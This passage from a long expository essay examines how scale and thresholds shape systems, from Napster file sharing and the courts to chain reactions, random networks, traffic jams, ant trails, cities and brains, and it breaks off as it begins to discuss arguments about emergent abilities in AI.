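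In their 2016 reply, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf said the estimate looked strange only because downloads were so unevenly spread. In most weeks a typical album had no downloads in their sample, while a few albums had many. Going from no German students on holiday to all of them on holiday added 8.3 downloads per album per week, less than the average for albums with any downloads that week. They got similar results when they controlled for anything that affected all albums in a given week and used other sources of variation, such as whether a band was touring Germany.

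The reply shows how such a number can arise, but the effect still seems large for a country with 13.5% of the users in their data. The second set of results is more persuasive because it does not depend on the overall effect of the holidays. They also pointed out that American households without a computer spent 43% less on CDs in 2004 than in 1999, though those households were unlikely to be sharing files. A weakness of this comparison is that many households bought computers in those years, and the ones that still had none may have been older or poorer.

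Other researchers found larger losses. Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel surveyed American college students and found that, across all the music the students acquired in 2003, every five albums downloaded displaced the sale of one CD. They found no effect on sales of the biggest hits. The students valued the albums they had bought at $15.91 on average and those they had downloaded at $10.66, which was less than the average price of a CD. That helps explain why most downloads did not replace a purchase. In their 2010 review of the research, *File Sharing and Copyright*, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf concluded that file sharing caused no more than 20% of the then-recent decline in music sales. Liebowitz and some other economists attribute much more of the decline to file sharing.

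File sharing probably reduced sales, but how much is still disputed. The 2002 data are a poor guide to later years. Transfers were slow then and many never finished, so a download was a worse substitute for a CD than it became once fast connections were common.

Lower sales could also have reduced the supply of good new music. Waldfogel tested this in 2012 with three measures of quality. One counted how many albums from each year appeared on critics' later lists of the best music. The other two tracked how much airplay and sales each year's music still had, adjusted for its age. None of the measures declined after Napster, and the two based on airplay and sales rose. This does not prove that the loss of revenue was harmless, because computers had also made it much cheaper to record and release an album, and the savings may have made up for the lost income.

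### How the courts treated scale

US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and personal copying at home has a better chance of qualifying than commercial copying. In the 1984 Sony case, the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programs on video recorders to watch later. Napster argued that its users were doing something similar when they sampled music before buying it or downloaded songs they already owned on CD.

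District Judge Marilyn Patel rejected the argument in August 2000. She agreed that trading MP3s was not typical commercial activity, because the record companies had not shown that most users downloaded music to sell it. But she cited "the vast scale of Napster use among anonymous individuals" in ruling that these were not private uses. She also reasoned that sending a file to an anonymous stranger cannot be personal use. That reasoning would apply even to a single transfer on a tiny network. Napster had relied on a government report about home taping, but the record companies pointed out that the report's definition covered "a household and its normal circle of friends, rather than the public." Patel said the definition did not bind her, but she thought it exposed flaws in Napster's position.

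In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, upheld the trial judge's findings on fair use. It held that the copying was commercial because users sent files to strangers and got free copies of music they would ordinarily have had to buy. It did not repeat the trial judge's remark about vast scale on this point. The number of users mattered more when the court considered people who downloaded songs they already owned. A song on Napster's list became "available to millions of other individuals," whereas someone who recorded a television program exposed the copy only to herself.

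Scale was also relevant to the case because of a test from the Sony decision, under which a court considers whether noncommercial copying would harm the market if it became widespread. A practice can therefore fail the test even when few people engage in it. The appeals judges concluded that Napster itself was probably liable because it knew of specific infringing files and could have blocked them but did not. This liability did not depend on the company's size.

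### Separating scale from other causes

Splitting 100,000 Napster users into a thousand separate groups of 100 would limit which songs they could find, even if they kept the same music files and connections they would have on a single network. Most groups would still have any given song offered by one person in 100, so people could copy plenty of popular music. But only about ten of the 100,000 people would have a rare song offered by one person in 10,000, and at most about 1,000 people would be in a group that included one of them. On a single network, nearly everyone could find that song. The software and the total number of people are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many people can reach one another.

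Napster was also divided in this way to some extent. Each user could search only the group of servers she was assigned to, so a search covered far fewer collections than there were registered users. Even so, people found music on Napster that they could not buy. Logie met a store employee of about 60 who used it to get songs from his old records that the record companies had never released on CD.

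Rare songs had little to do with the threat to the industry. The record companies told the court that they depended on hits, which might make up only 10 or 15% of the albums they released, and file sharers also concentrated on popular music. A fairly small network could supply those songs. If each user buys one fewer CD a year, the industry loses a thousand sales to a thousand users and ten million to ten million. The loss grows in proportion to the number of users and doesn't change in kind, although at some point it becomes large enough to provoke a lawsuit or close a record store.

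Suppose instead that Napster had its millions of users but no MP3 compression, or no fast connections. The table gives the time one user needs to send another a song. The song is 40 megabits as an MP3, as in the earlier example, and about 440 megabits uncompressed.

| Speed of the connection | MP3 | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|
| Dial-up modem, 56 kilobits per second | 12 minutes | 2 hours 11 minutes |
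| Home broadband, 500 kilobits per second | 80 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Campus network, 10 megabits per second | 4 seconds | 44 seconds |

With both compression and broadband, a song took less time to send than to play. With only one of them, copying was still practical for a patient user. With neither, a 12-song album would have taken more than a day to send. More users could not have solved this problem, since each would have added another slow connection and another request for music. Students on campus networks could have exchanged uncompressed songs for a while, but not in the same numbers. At Northwestern, the same songs without compression would have produced at least twice the traffic that the university's servers were carrying for all purposes.

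The fall in the cost of copying music was a change in kind, and it did not depend on the number of users. Even two people with computers could copy a song any number of times for almost nothing and without further loss of quality. The change in who could distribute music did not depend on the number of users either. As Steinmueller notes, a bootlegger who wanted to supply strangers in other countries had needed duplicating equipment and a way to ship the copies. With the internet, anyone who owned a CD could supply them from home. Napster made this much easier by showing users who had which song.

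The wider availability of music was the only change in kind that required many users, and only because file sharers relied on one another's collections. Licensed services later offered a wide choice without relying on users' collections. By 2010, a Spotify subscriber could choose from more than eight million tracks, and would have had the same choice as the only customer.

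## Systems that change at a critical size or density

Hajek and Zhu's missing-piece instability begins when users arrive faster than a fixed rate. Nuclear chain reactions, random networks, traffic and ant trails also have thresholds, and the same arithmetic explains much of how each behaves.

Suppose each event in a system triggers k further events on average. After n generations, one starting event has led to an average of k^n events. At first, it matters little whether k is slightly below or slightly above 1. After ten generations, k = 0.98 leaves 0.82 of the starting number and k = 1.02 gives 1.22 times that number. After 500 generations, k = 0.98 leaves about 0.00004 of the starting number and k = 1.02 multiplies it by about 20,000, so a 4% difference in k has produced an almost 500-million-fold difference in the number of events.

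The change when k passes 1 is sharp because the process repeats so often, not because any single event behaves differently. There is some warning below the threshold, because the total number of events that each starting event leads to, counting itself, is 1/(1 − k). This is 10 when k is 0.9, 50 when k is 0.98 and 1,000 when k is 0.999.

### Uranium

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Some neutrons enter a nucleus without splitting it, and others escape through the surface. Doubling the width of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The critical mass is the mass at which k reaches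 1.

Increasing the size of the lump, however, only reduces the share of neutrons that escape. If k would be below 1 even in an infinitely large lump, no amount of material can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium metal cannot sustain one on its own because more than 99% of it is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. To get a chain reaction, physicists had to separate out the rarer uranium-235 or surround the natural metal with a material such as graphite, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium-235.

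Physicists understood the threshold before anyone had crossed it. Rudolf Peierls, in Birmingham, derived a formula for the critical mass in 1939, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). Early the next year, his colleague Otto Frisch suggested that they consider pure uranium-235. They calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams and "looked at each other, stunned," according to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020). The correct figure for a sphere is 46 kilograms. Their estimate was too low because they had assumed that a uranium-235 nucleus was a much bigger target for neutrons than measurements by the American physicist Merle Tuve indicated. Mass grows as the cube of the radius, so an error of little more than fourfold in the critical radius made the mass wrong by a factor of 77.

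Enrico Fermi's group located the threshold of the first reactor much more accurately, because they could take measurements as they approached it. In the fall of 1942 they stacked graphite bricks containing lumps of uranium and uranium oxide in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the center of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. According to *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi 1952), if k for an infinitely large pile were exactly 1, the foil's activity A would grow as the square of the pile's effective radius R, and R²/A would stay constant. If that k were above 1, A would approach infinity as the pile neared the critical size, and R²/A would fall to zero.

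| Layers in the pile | Activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | rises without limit | – |

The activity in the second column climbs faster and faster, so the limit is hard to estimate from it. The third column is much easier to extend. A straight line through the values at layers 29 and 36 reaches zero at layer 49, and a line through those at 51 and 54 reaches it at layer 56, which is where Fermi put the critical point. The early forecast erred on the safe side by placing the critical point too early, and the forecasts improved as the pile grew.

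The group stopped at layer 57. The pile had become critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required, according to the US government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, republished by Atomic Archive. The designers had deliberately left a margin, and earlier tests had also underestimated k. Fermi put the error in k at only 0.003 or 0.004, but k could exceed 1 by only a small amount. It would have been about 1.054 in an infinitely large pile of the same materials, and it was 1.0006 in the real one.

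On December 2, 1942, Fermi's group pulled out the last strip of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and the reaction began to grow, doubling only about once a minute. Most neutrons appear at the moment of fission, but a small percentage come later, from the decay of the fragments, and this pile needed those late neutrons to bring k above 1. If the immediate neutrons alone bring k above 1, the system is explosive. A system can therefore have an exact critical size and still change slowly after passing it. When the group left a control strip one centimeter outside its critical position, the reaction took about four hours to double.

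### Random networks

The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi found a similar threshold in networks around 1960. They considered a very large number of nodes, with random pairs linked until each node has c links on average. If c is small, the network consists of tiny clusters. Following the links from one node leads to c new nodes on average, and each of those leads to about c more, so c plays the same role as k. Once c exceeds 1, a single cluster contains a definite share S of all the nodes.

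A node lies outside this cluster only if none of its links leads into it. On average a node has cS links into the cluster, and when links form at random the chance of having none is e^(−cS). The share outside, 1 − S, must equal this chance, so

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

The equation always has the solution S = 0, and it has a positive solution only when c is above 1. The largest cluster's share is 0 up to c = 1, then 2% at c = 1.01, 18% at 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. The share rises continuously from zero, but steeply. Going from c = 1 to c = 1.1 takes one extra link for every 20 nodes.

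Adding nodes pushes a network over the threshold only if it raises c, the average number of links per node. Suppose any two people in a town have a 1 in 1,000 chance of knowing each other. With 500 people, c is about 0.5 and there is no large cluster. With 2,000 people, c is about 2, and chains of acquaintances connect about 80% of the town. But if c stays at 0.5 as the town grows, the large cluster never forms. Physicists study such thresholds in percolation theory, and some researchers have used them to model how neural networks learn.

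### Why small systems have blurred thresholds

The equation for S is exact only for an infinite network. At c = 1, the largest cluster among n nodes typically has on the order of n^(2/3) members, which is about 10% of a network of 1,000, 1% of a network of a million and 0.1% of a network of a billion. The change happens over a range of c that narrows at the same rate, from roughly 0.1 on either side of 1 to 0.01 and then 0.001. For networks of 1,000 nodes, a plot of the largest cluster's average size against c would show no obvious break.

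Chance blurs the threshold because k is an average, and a given event may trigger several others or none. If the number triggered varies at random in the same way as the number of links in the network, the chance that a chain from one event never dies out satisfies the equation for S, with k in place of c. At k = 1.02, that chance is only about 4%. A chain from a single event will almost certainly die out even though k is above the threshold, but with 100 independent starts there is a 98% chance that at least one chain keeps going. Fermi's pile had a constant supply of starts because uranium emits some neutrons spontaneously.

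Science News describes a similar change in locusts. Researchers put increasing numbers of them in a small area. A few locusts wandered at random, ten formed bands that often changed direction, and 30 marched together. The group of ten resembles Anderson's ammonia molecule, which keeps turning inside out, while larger molecules stay as they are. But the area was the same size throughout, so number and density rose together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

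### Traffic jams

On a road, the density of cars matters more than their number. When a driver slows down, the driver behind reacts a moment later and, if the gap is short, has to brake harder. Here k is the ratio of each driver's slowdown to that of the driver ahead. When gaps are long, k is below 1 and the disturbance fades, but when they are short, k is above 1 and one driver braking lightly can force a car farther back to stop.

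In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues tested whether this could happen on a road with no obstruction. They put 22 vehicles on a circular single-lane track 230 meters around, and the drivers tried to keep to 30 kilometers per hour. *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, in the mathematics magazine Plus, reports that traffic flowed smoothly at first, but then a wave of slow traffic formed and moved backward around the circle. Some cars almost stopped, and others sped up to 40 kilometers per hour to catch the car in front.

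A test at one density cannot locate a threshold, so several of the same researchers later varied the number of cars. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) had students drive between 10 and 40 cars of the same model around a 314-meter circle in the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars or fewer, and jams formed with 28 to 34. With 28 cars, and again with 30, the researchers saw both free and jammed flow.

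They put the critical density on the track between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per meter. On expressways it is about 0.025, but free traffic there moves at about 120 kilometers per hour, compared with about 40 on the track. If a car going three times as fast needs three times the gap, the expressway figure implies a threshold of 0.075 on the track, which is close to the measured range.

Adding cars to a freely flowing road increases the number that pass a given point each minute, but past the threshold, when traffic is jammed, adding cars reduces that number.

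Tadaki and colleagues, however, left out five sessions from the first day, with 20 to 40 cars, because the drivers had been extremely cautious and speeds had not become more uneven as density rose. That left no data between 12 and 25 cars and only one session with 25. Leaving out results that don't fit the theory weakens a test of it, even when there is a plausible reason. The omitted sessions also suggest that the threshold depends on how people drive. The experiment on the circular track shows that a jam can form without a bottleneck, contrary to what some traffic engineers believe, but it doesn't show how often this happens on real roads.

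### Ant trails

An ant that finds food leaves a trail of chemicals called pheromones on its way back to the nest. Other ants that come across the trail tend to follow it and add their own pheromones. The chemicals evaporate, so a trail disappears unless enough ants use it. Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks argued in *Phase transition between disordered and ordered foraging in Pharaoh's ants* (2001) that a colony therefore needs a minimum number of workers to forage in an organized way.

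Myers (2006), in *Phase Transitions in Insect Populations*, a student essay, sets out their model. If n is the number of ants in the colony and x the number foraging at the food source, then x changes at the rate

dx/dt = (α + βx)(n − x) − sx/(s + x)

The first term is the rate at which ants arrive at the food. Each ant not yet there has a chance α per unit of time of finding the food on its own and a chance βx of finding it by the trail. The second term is the rate at which ants lose the trail. The constant s sets how strong a trail must be before ants follow it reliably. On a weak new trail, each ant recruits about βn others per unit of time and stays for about one unit, so k is roughly βn and grows with the colony.

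Ants are less likely to lose a strong trail, so a colony may be able to keep a trail it could not have started. Suppose β is 0.001, s is 100, and no ants find the food alone. A trail can grow from almost nothing only if the colony has more than 1,000 ants, but an existing trail can survive in a colony of about 530. In a colony of 700, a trail with fewer than 55 ants fades away, while one with more grows until about 545 ants are using it. This dependence on past conditions is called hysteresis.

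Beekman and colleagues placed a feeder of sugar solution 50 centimeters from the nest and counted the ants that came. Myers reports that the number at the feeder did not rise in colonies of fewer than 600 ants. It rose on average in larger colonies, though not in every trial. Science News gives the threshold as 700 ants.

The researchers then tested for hysteresis. They placed the feeder beside the nest until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, then moved it back to its usual place. Colonies of 300 gained nothing from this. In colonies of 700, the number of ants at the feeder rose by an average of 4.6 with help and 2.6 without, with a spread of 3.3 in both cases. The difference is in the predicted direction but small compared with the spread. Myers also points out that two colonies of the same size may contain different numbers of foragers, which would make the results vary even without hysteresis.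 The experiment is better evidence for a minimum colony size than for a sudden jump.

*Walk this way*, a later modeling study, notes that trails also form less reliably in small populations because the amount of pheromone fluctuates more by chance. *Recruitment Strategies and Colony Size in Ants* accepts that Pharaoh's ants need a minimum number of ants for their trails to work, but this result may not apply to other species, since the paper warns that some lay trails only to find their own way.

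### Water

Water is a common example of emergence, but its wetness and its freezing illustrate different things. A single water molecule is not wet. McKenzie describes wetness as a property of many molecules in the liquid state. Wetness therefore depends on the number of molecules, but nobody has identified a critical number at which it begins.

Science News compares the ants' switch to water turning into ice. The comparison fits the abrupt change that the model predicts, but the ants change their behavior because there are more of them, while water freezes because its temperature falls to 0°C. A liter of water can freeze without any more being added, and adding more water at 20°C will never produce ice.

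Size does matter to freezing in two ways. A cluster of a few dozen molecules freezes over a range of temperatures instead of at an exact point, which is another case of blurring. And very clean water can stay liquid well below 0°C, because a speck of ice melts again unless it is larger than a critical size, just as a trail in the colony of 700 fades if it has fewer than 55 ants.

### How well theory predicts a threshold

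For neutrons, random links, cars and ants, researchers knew how one part affects the next and could measure the quantity that was growing. That was enough to predict that a threshold should exist. Predicting where it lies was harder, and the difficulty depended on the parts. For a random network, the threshold follows from mathematics alone. For uranium, physicists also had to measure how readily a nucleus captures or scatters neutrons and how often it splits. These properties are the same for every uranium-235 nucleus, so one good set of measurements was enough. Individual drivers differ, as do individual ants, and drivers can change their behavior overnight, as they did in the Nagoya Dome. A threshold measured on one group of drivers may therefore be wrong for the next.

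## Systems in which gradual growth makes new functions possible

Many systems gain new functions as they grow, without crossing a threshold like uranium's critical mass. Growth may make room for more parts, bring in enough customers to support a specialist, or make an old idea cheap enough to use. In each case, something besides size had to change.

### Room for structure

DNA is a chain of units called bases, which come in four kinds. Each position can hold any of the four, so a chain of n bases has 4^n possible sequences. A chain of ten bases has about a million, and a chain of 100 has about 10^60. Each added base multiplies the number by four, however long the chain already is.

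A DNA chain has a minimum length only when it has to serve a particular function. Cells build proteins from 20 standard amino acids, and DNA specifies their order. Two bases have 16 possible sequences, too few to specify 20 amino acids. Three bases have 64, and cells use three for each amino acid. A protein of 300 amino acids therefore requires 900 bases.

A longer DNA chain does nothing unless the cell has machinery to read it, and the cell must also copy it more accurately. If a cell miscopies one base in 1,000, it copies a chain of 1,000 bases perfectly 37% of the time, but it copies a chain of 10,000 perfectly only about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells with long genomes have enzymes that correct copying errors. Extra DNA does not guarantee extra function, since an onion cell has about five times as much DNA as a human cell.

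Adding transistors, the electronic switches in computers, also made new functions possible. The first commercial transistor radio, sold in 1954, had four. A circuit that does simple arithmetic needs about 170, and Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300. Engineers also needed a new design, since using 2,300 transistors to copy the radio's circuit would only produce 575 radios, and they needed more reliable parts. If each transistor has a 99.9% chance of working, all four in a radio will work 99.6% of the time, but all 2,300 in a processor will work only 10% of the time.

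Once engineers had built a processor that could follow a stored program, adding transistors mostly changed which calculations were fast and cheap enough to be worth doing. Given enough time and memory, a small processor can calculate anything that a large one can.

### Falling cost

Early computers ran one program at a time, and an operator loaded each one by hand. Suppose loading takes five minutes. If a typical program runs for five hours, the machine is idle less than 2% of the time. On a machine 100 times as fast, the program takes three minutes, and the machine is idle more than 60% of the time. An operating system, a program that manages other programs, then becomes worthwhile because it can start the next program itself. General Motors and North American Aviation wrote an early operating system for an IBM computer in 1956.

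Faster processors also reduced the time the operating system took to switch between users' programs. Suppose each switch requires 10,000 steps. At 1,000 steps per second, a switch takes ten seconds, so giving 20 users one turn each requires more than three minutes of switching. At a million steps per second, a switch takes a hundredth of a second. If each turn lasts a tenth of a second, all 20 users get a turn about every two seconds, and switching uses about 9% of the machine's time.

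Sharing a computer in this way was a new function that gradually became worth the cost. No particular speed made it possible. It also required enough memory to hold several programs, a clock that could interrupt a running program, and people to write the operating system. Cheaper storage later helped make statistical learning practical in a similarly gradual way.

### Larger markets

In "That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market", a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the economist Adam Smith argued that people can specialize only as far as they can exchange what they make. A nail maker who produces 1,000 nails a day makes 300,000 in 300 working days. Smith thought that a remote part of the Scottish Highlands would not buy even 1,000 a year, so nobody there could live by making nails. If each household bought 100 nails a year, the nail maker would need 3,000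 households. Different trades need different numbers of customers, so they become viable one after another as a market grows, just as different songs became easy to find on Napster at different numbers of users.

The growth that matters here is in the number of customers, not workers. Adam Smith's pin factory had only ten workers, who divided the job into separate steps and made 48,000 pins a day, but they needed a large market to sell them all.

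A seller's market includes only the customers the seller can reach, so better transport can enlarge it even if the population stays the same. Smith calculated that six or eight men on a ship could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as 50 wagons with 100 men and 400 horses.

### Population and tools

A larger population may also keep skills that a smaller one would lose. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed this to explain why the people of Tasmania had so few kinds of tools when Europeans arrived. In his model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. They typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary with a spread β, and a few do better than the person they copied. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

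Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A skill improves if N is above e^(α/β − 0.577) and decays if N is below it. This critical number is about 620 if α is seven times β, 1,670 if it is eight times β, and 4,550 if it is nine times β. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a given skill, enough to sustain a skill with the first ratio but not the other two. Harder skills have higher critical numbers, so a shrinking population would lose them first.

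Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while the mainlanders had almost all of these and hundreds more. One Tasmanian site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago, and later none. Henrich doubted that the climate was responsible, because people in colder Tierra del Fuego had bows, nets and sewn clothing.

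Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, replied that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy canoes, which were harder to make and should have disappeared first if Henrich was right. This is a serious objection to the Tasmanian example. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, left the Tasmanian case to a separate paper and argued that the theory did not depend on it.

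The two sides also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues argue that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that the effect of population disappears if children learn only from their parents. Henrich and colleagues answer that if people copy the best performer even part of the time, skills change more slowly but the critical number stays the same. That result assumes children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents.

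Evidence from other societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had more varied and complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside a rival explanation, and only two supported population size. According to *Expanding the causal menu*, the risk of running out of food is a better predictor of hunter-gatherers' tools than population size. Henrich and colleagues object that such studies count the people in each group, when what matters is how many people share information, including with other groups. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test until someone measures that sharing.

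Even where larger societies have better tools, the reason may be specialization, since a full-time blacksmith gets more practice than someone who also has to farm. In that case Smith's explanation would fit better than Henrich's, and the society would also have needed a way to feed people who did not grow food.

Access to more people can also make learning harder. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing planes made by one, two or four others. Over successive rounds, the planes flew farther only in the groups that saw one person's work. People in the other groups may have had too much to remember. Henrich and colleagues cite other experiments in which larger groups did better.

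### Cities

Cities combine large markets with many chances to learn from other people. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes and fitted the power law

Y = Y₀ × N^β

where N is a city's population, Y is a total such as its wages or its road surface, and Y₀ and β are constants. If β is 1, a city with twice the population has twice the total. If β is 1.15, it has 2^1.15, or 2.22, times the total, which is 11% more per person.

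| Quantity | Exponent β | Total in a city twice as large | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | 2.41 times | +21% |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | 2.23 times | +12% |
| Economic output, China | 1.15 | 2.22 times | +11% |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | 2.17 times | +9% |
| Housing, US | 1.00 | 2.00 times | none |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 1.78 times | −11% |
| Gasoline stations, US | 0.77 | 1.71 times | −15% |

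The formula has no critical population. When β is 1.15, each doubling of population raises output per person by 11%, whatever the city's size, and a city 1,000 times as large as a town produces about 2.8 times as much per person. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the higher exponents to social interaction and the lower ones to shared infrastructure.

The results depend on where a city's boundary lies. Bettencourt and colleagues used metropolitan areas, which include suburbs that send many commuters to the center. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, drew more than 20,000 sets of boundaries for England and Wales by varying the required population density and share of commuters. Total income rose roughly in proportion to population whichever boundaries they used. Patents rose faster than population (an exponent above 1) when they included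 places with at least 10,000 people, but they could not rule out proportional growth (an exponent of 1) when they raised the minimum to 50,000. The places with the most patents for their size included Cambridge, which has a major university, but not the biggest cities. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) notes that some quantities rise faster than population under one definition of a city and slower under another, so changing the definition can reverse the conclusion about whether larger cities have more or less per person.

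An exponent calculated by comparing cities also does not show what happens when one city grows. In *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) examined wages in 363 American metropolitan areas. When they compared the cities in 2006, the exponent was 1.13. When they followed each city from 1969 to 2015, the average exponent was between 4 and 5, probably because wages rose for reasons unrelated to city size. The 11% figure therefore describes the difference between two cities, one twice as large as the other, and does not predict what will happen if a city doubles in size.

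Some costs may rise faster than the benefits as a city grows. *Superlinear cities, finite limits* (Sarkar, 2026) models both as power laws of population. If benefits have an exponent of 1.15 and costs 1.25, and net benefit per person is highest in a city of 100,000, then total net benefit keeps rising until the city has about 7 million people, and costs exceed benefits above about 17 million. So a city can become worse for the average resident long before its total net benefit starts to fall. In 102 Australian urban areas, Sarkar found that average rent and commuting distance increased faster with population than average income did. Rent is also income for landlords, so this does not show that large Australian cities do more harm than good.

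Large cities also needed sanitation. For much of the 17th and 18th centuries, more people died in London than were born there, and the city grew because people moved in.

### The square-cube law

Animals face a stricter version of the same problem. *On Being the Right Size* (1926), an essay by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, explains why an animal cannot grow much larger and keep its shape. If every length increases by a factor of s, areas increase by s² and volumes by s³, a relation called the square-cube law. Because of this law, a larger lump of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, but a larger animal puts more weight on each square centimetre of bone, until the bones can no longer support it.

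Haldane imagined a giant 60 feet tall, ten times as tall as a man and with the same proportions. The giant would weigh 1,000 times as much, but his bones would have only 100 times the cross-section, so each square inch of bone would carry ten times the load. A human thighbone breaks under about ten times a person's weight, so the giant would break his legs when he tried to walk. Heavy animals such as rhinoceroses have short, thick legs that can support their weight.

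A tiny worm can take in all the oxygen it needs through its skin. If it grew ten times as long and kept its shape, it would have 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the skin. Haldane assumed that oxygen needs grow in proportion to weight, so each patch of skin would have to absorb ten times as much. But Bettencourt and colleagues note that across species, energy use rises only as the 3/4 power of body mass. By that rule, the larger worm would need 178 times as much oxygen, or 1.8 times as much through each patch of skin. It would still struggle to get enough oxygen to the middle of its body, because the oxygen would have to diffuse ten times as far, which takes 100 times as long.

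Large animals therefore have lungs or gills with heavily folded surfaces to take in oxygen, and blood to carry it. Haldane wrote of the higher animals that "they are more complicated because they are larger." As with early Gnutella, growth alone made the old design fail, and a new design allowed further growth.

### Brains

People who expect larger neural networks to gain new abilities often compare humans with other primates. Humans have language and mathematics, and their brains seem to be larger versions of ape brains. Whether this counts as growth producing new abilities depends partly on what one measures.

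Brain weight is a poor measure, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. Another measure compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body weight. Humans score highest by a wide margin, but capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, which behave more flexibly. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported these figures for one African elephant, alongside earlier averages for humans.

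| Part of the brain | Neurons, human | Neurons, elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 6 billion |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 251 billion |
| Everything else | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion |
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 257 billion |

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is important for planning and language. The cerebellum, at the back, helps control movement and contributes to thought.

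In most mammals, larger brains have their neurons spaced farther apart, but this happens less in primates. A primate therefore gains more neurons than a rodent does from the same increase in brain size. Herculano-Houzel has estimated that a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have as many neurons as a person. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the expected mass for a primate brain with that many neurons, and is remarkable only for how many it has. Gorillas and orangutans have about a third as many. If this scaled-up-primate hypothesis is right, the human brain did not need a new way of packing neurons.

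The hypothesis is about the number of neurons in a brain, and it does not establish that this number explains what people can do. Before the elephant study, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to cognitive ability. By that measure, elephants should be far ahead of humans. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues then concluded that the cortex was what mattered, and suggested that elephants need the extra cerebellar neurons to control their trunks and to communicate with very low sounds. This may well be true, but they narrowed the claim after seeing the result, so it has to be tested on other species.

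Whales may fail that test. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a 2024 review, puts the number of cortical neurons at 6 to 11 billion in large-brained species such as whales and elephants, and 12 to 16 billion in humans. But Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion. Differences in counting methods may explain some of the disagreement. Three studies of the human cortex, summarized in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, reached averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. If the pilot whale figure is even roughly right, the number of cortical neurons alone cannot explain human abilities. There is also no agreed scale for ranking a whale's abilities against an ape's. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, rejects the idea that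 large-brained primates are uniformly more intelligent than other mammals.

The organization of the brain may also have changed. The prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, makes up nearly 30% of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, whose figures come from the early 20th-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann. In 2016 Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted neurons instead and found about 8% of them in the prefrontal region in both humans and other primates. They drew the region's boundary differently, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Even if the shares are equal, the neurons may be connected differently.

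More neurons also need more energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and Herculano-Houzel has argued that cooking made this possible by letting people get more energy from their food. Children also take many years to grow up, which gives them time to learn from others. Much of what people can now do depends on knowledge that earlier generations built up, since people have had brains of about the modern size for at least 200,000 years but writing for only about 5,000. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to give a chimpanzee three times as many neurons and change nothing else.

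## How cases from other fields are used to argue about AI

Several writers have cited brains, ant colonies and uranium as reasons to expect surprising changes when AI developers enlarge neural networks, as they routinely do. *Emergent Behavior*, a wiki page on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the simplest form of the argument, that complex systems in nature have gained new properties as they grew, so an AI system might do the same. Steinhardt developed the argument much further in his January 2022 post and a follow-up.

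### Steinhardt's argument

His reasoning has five steps.

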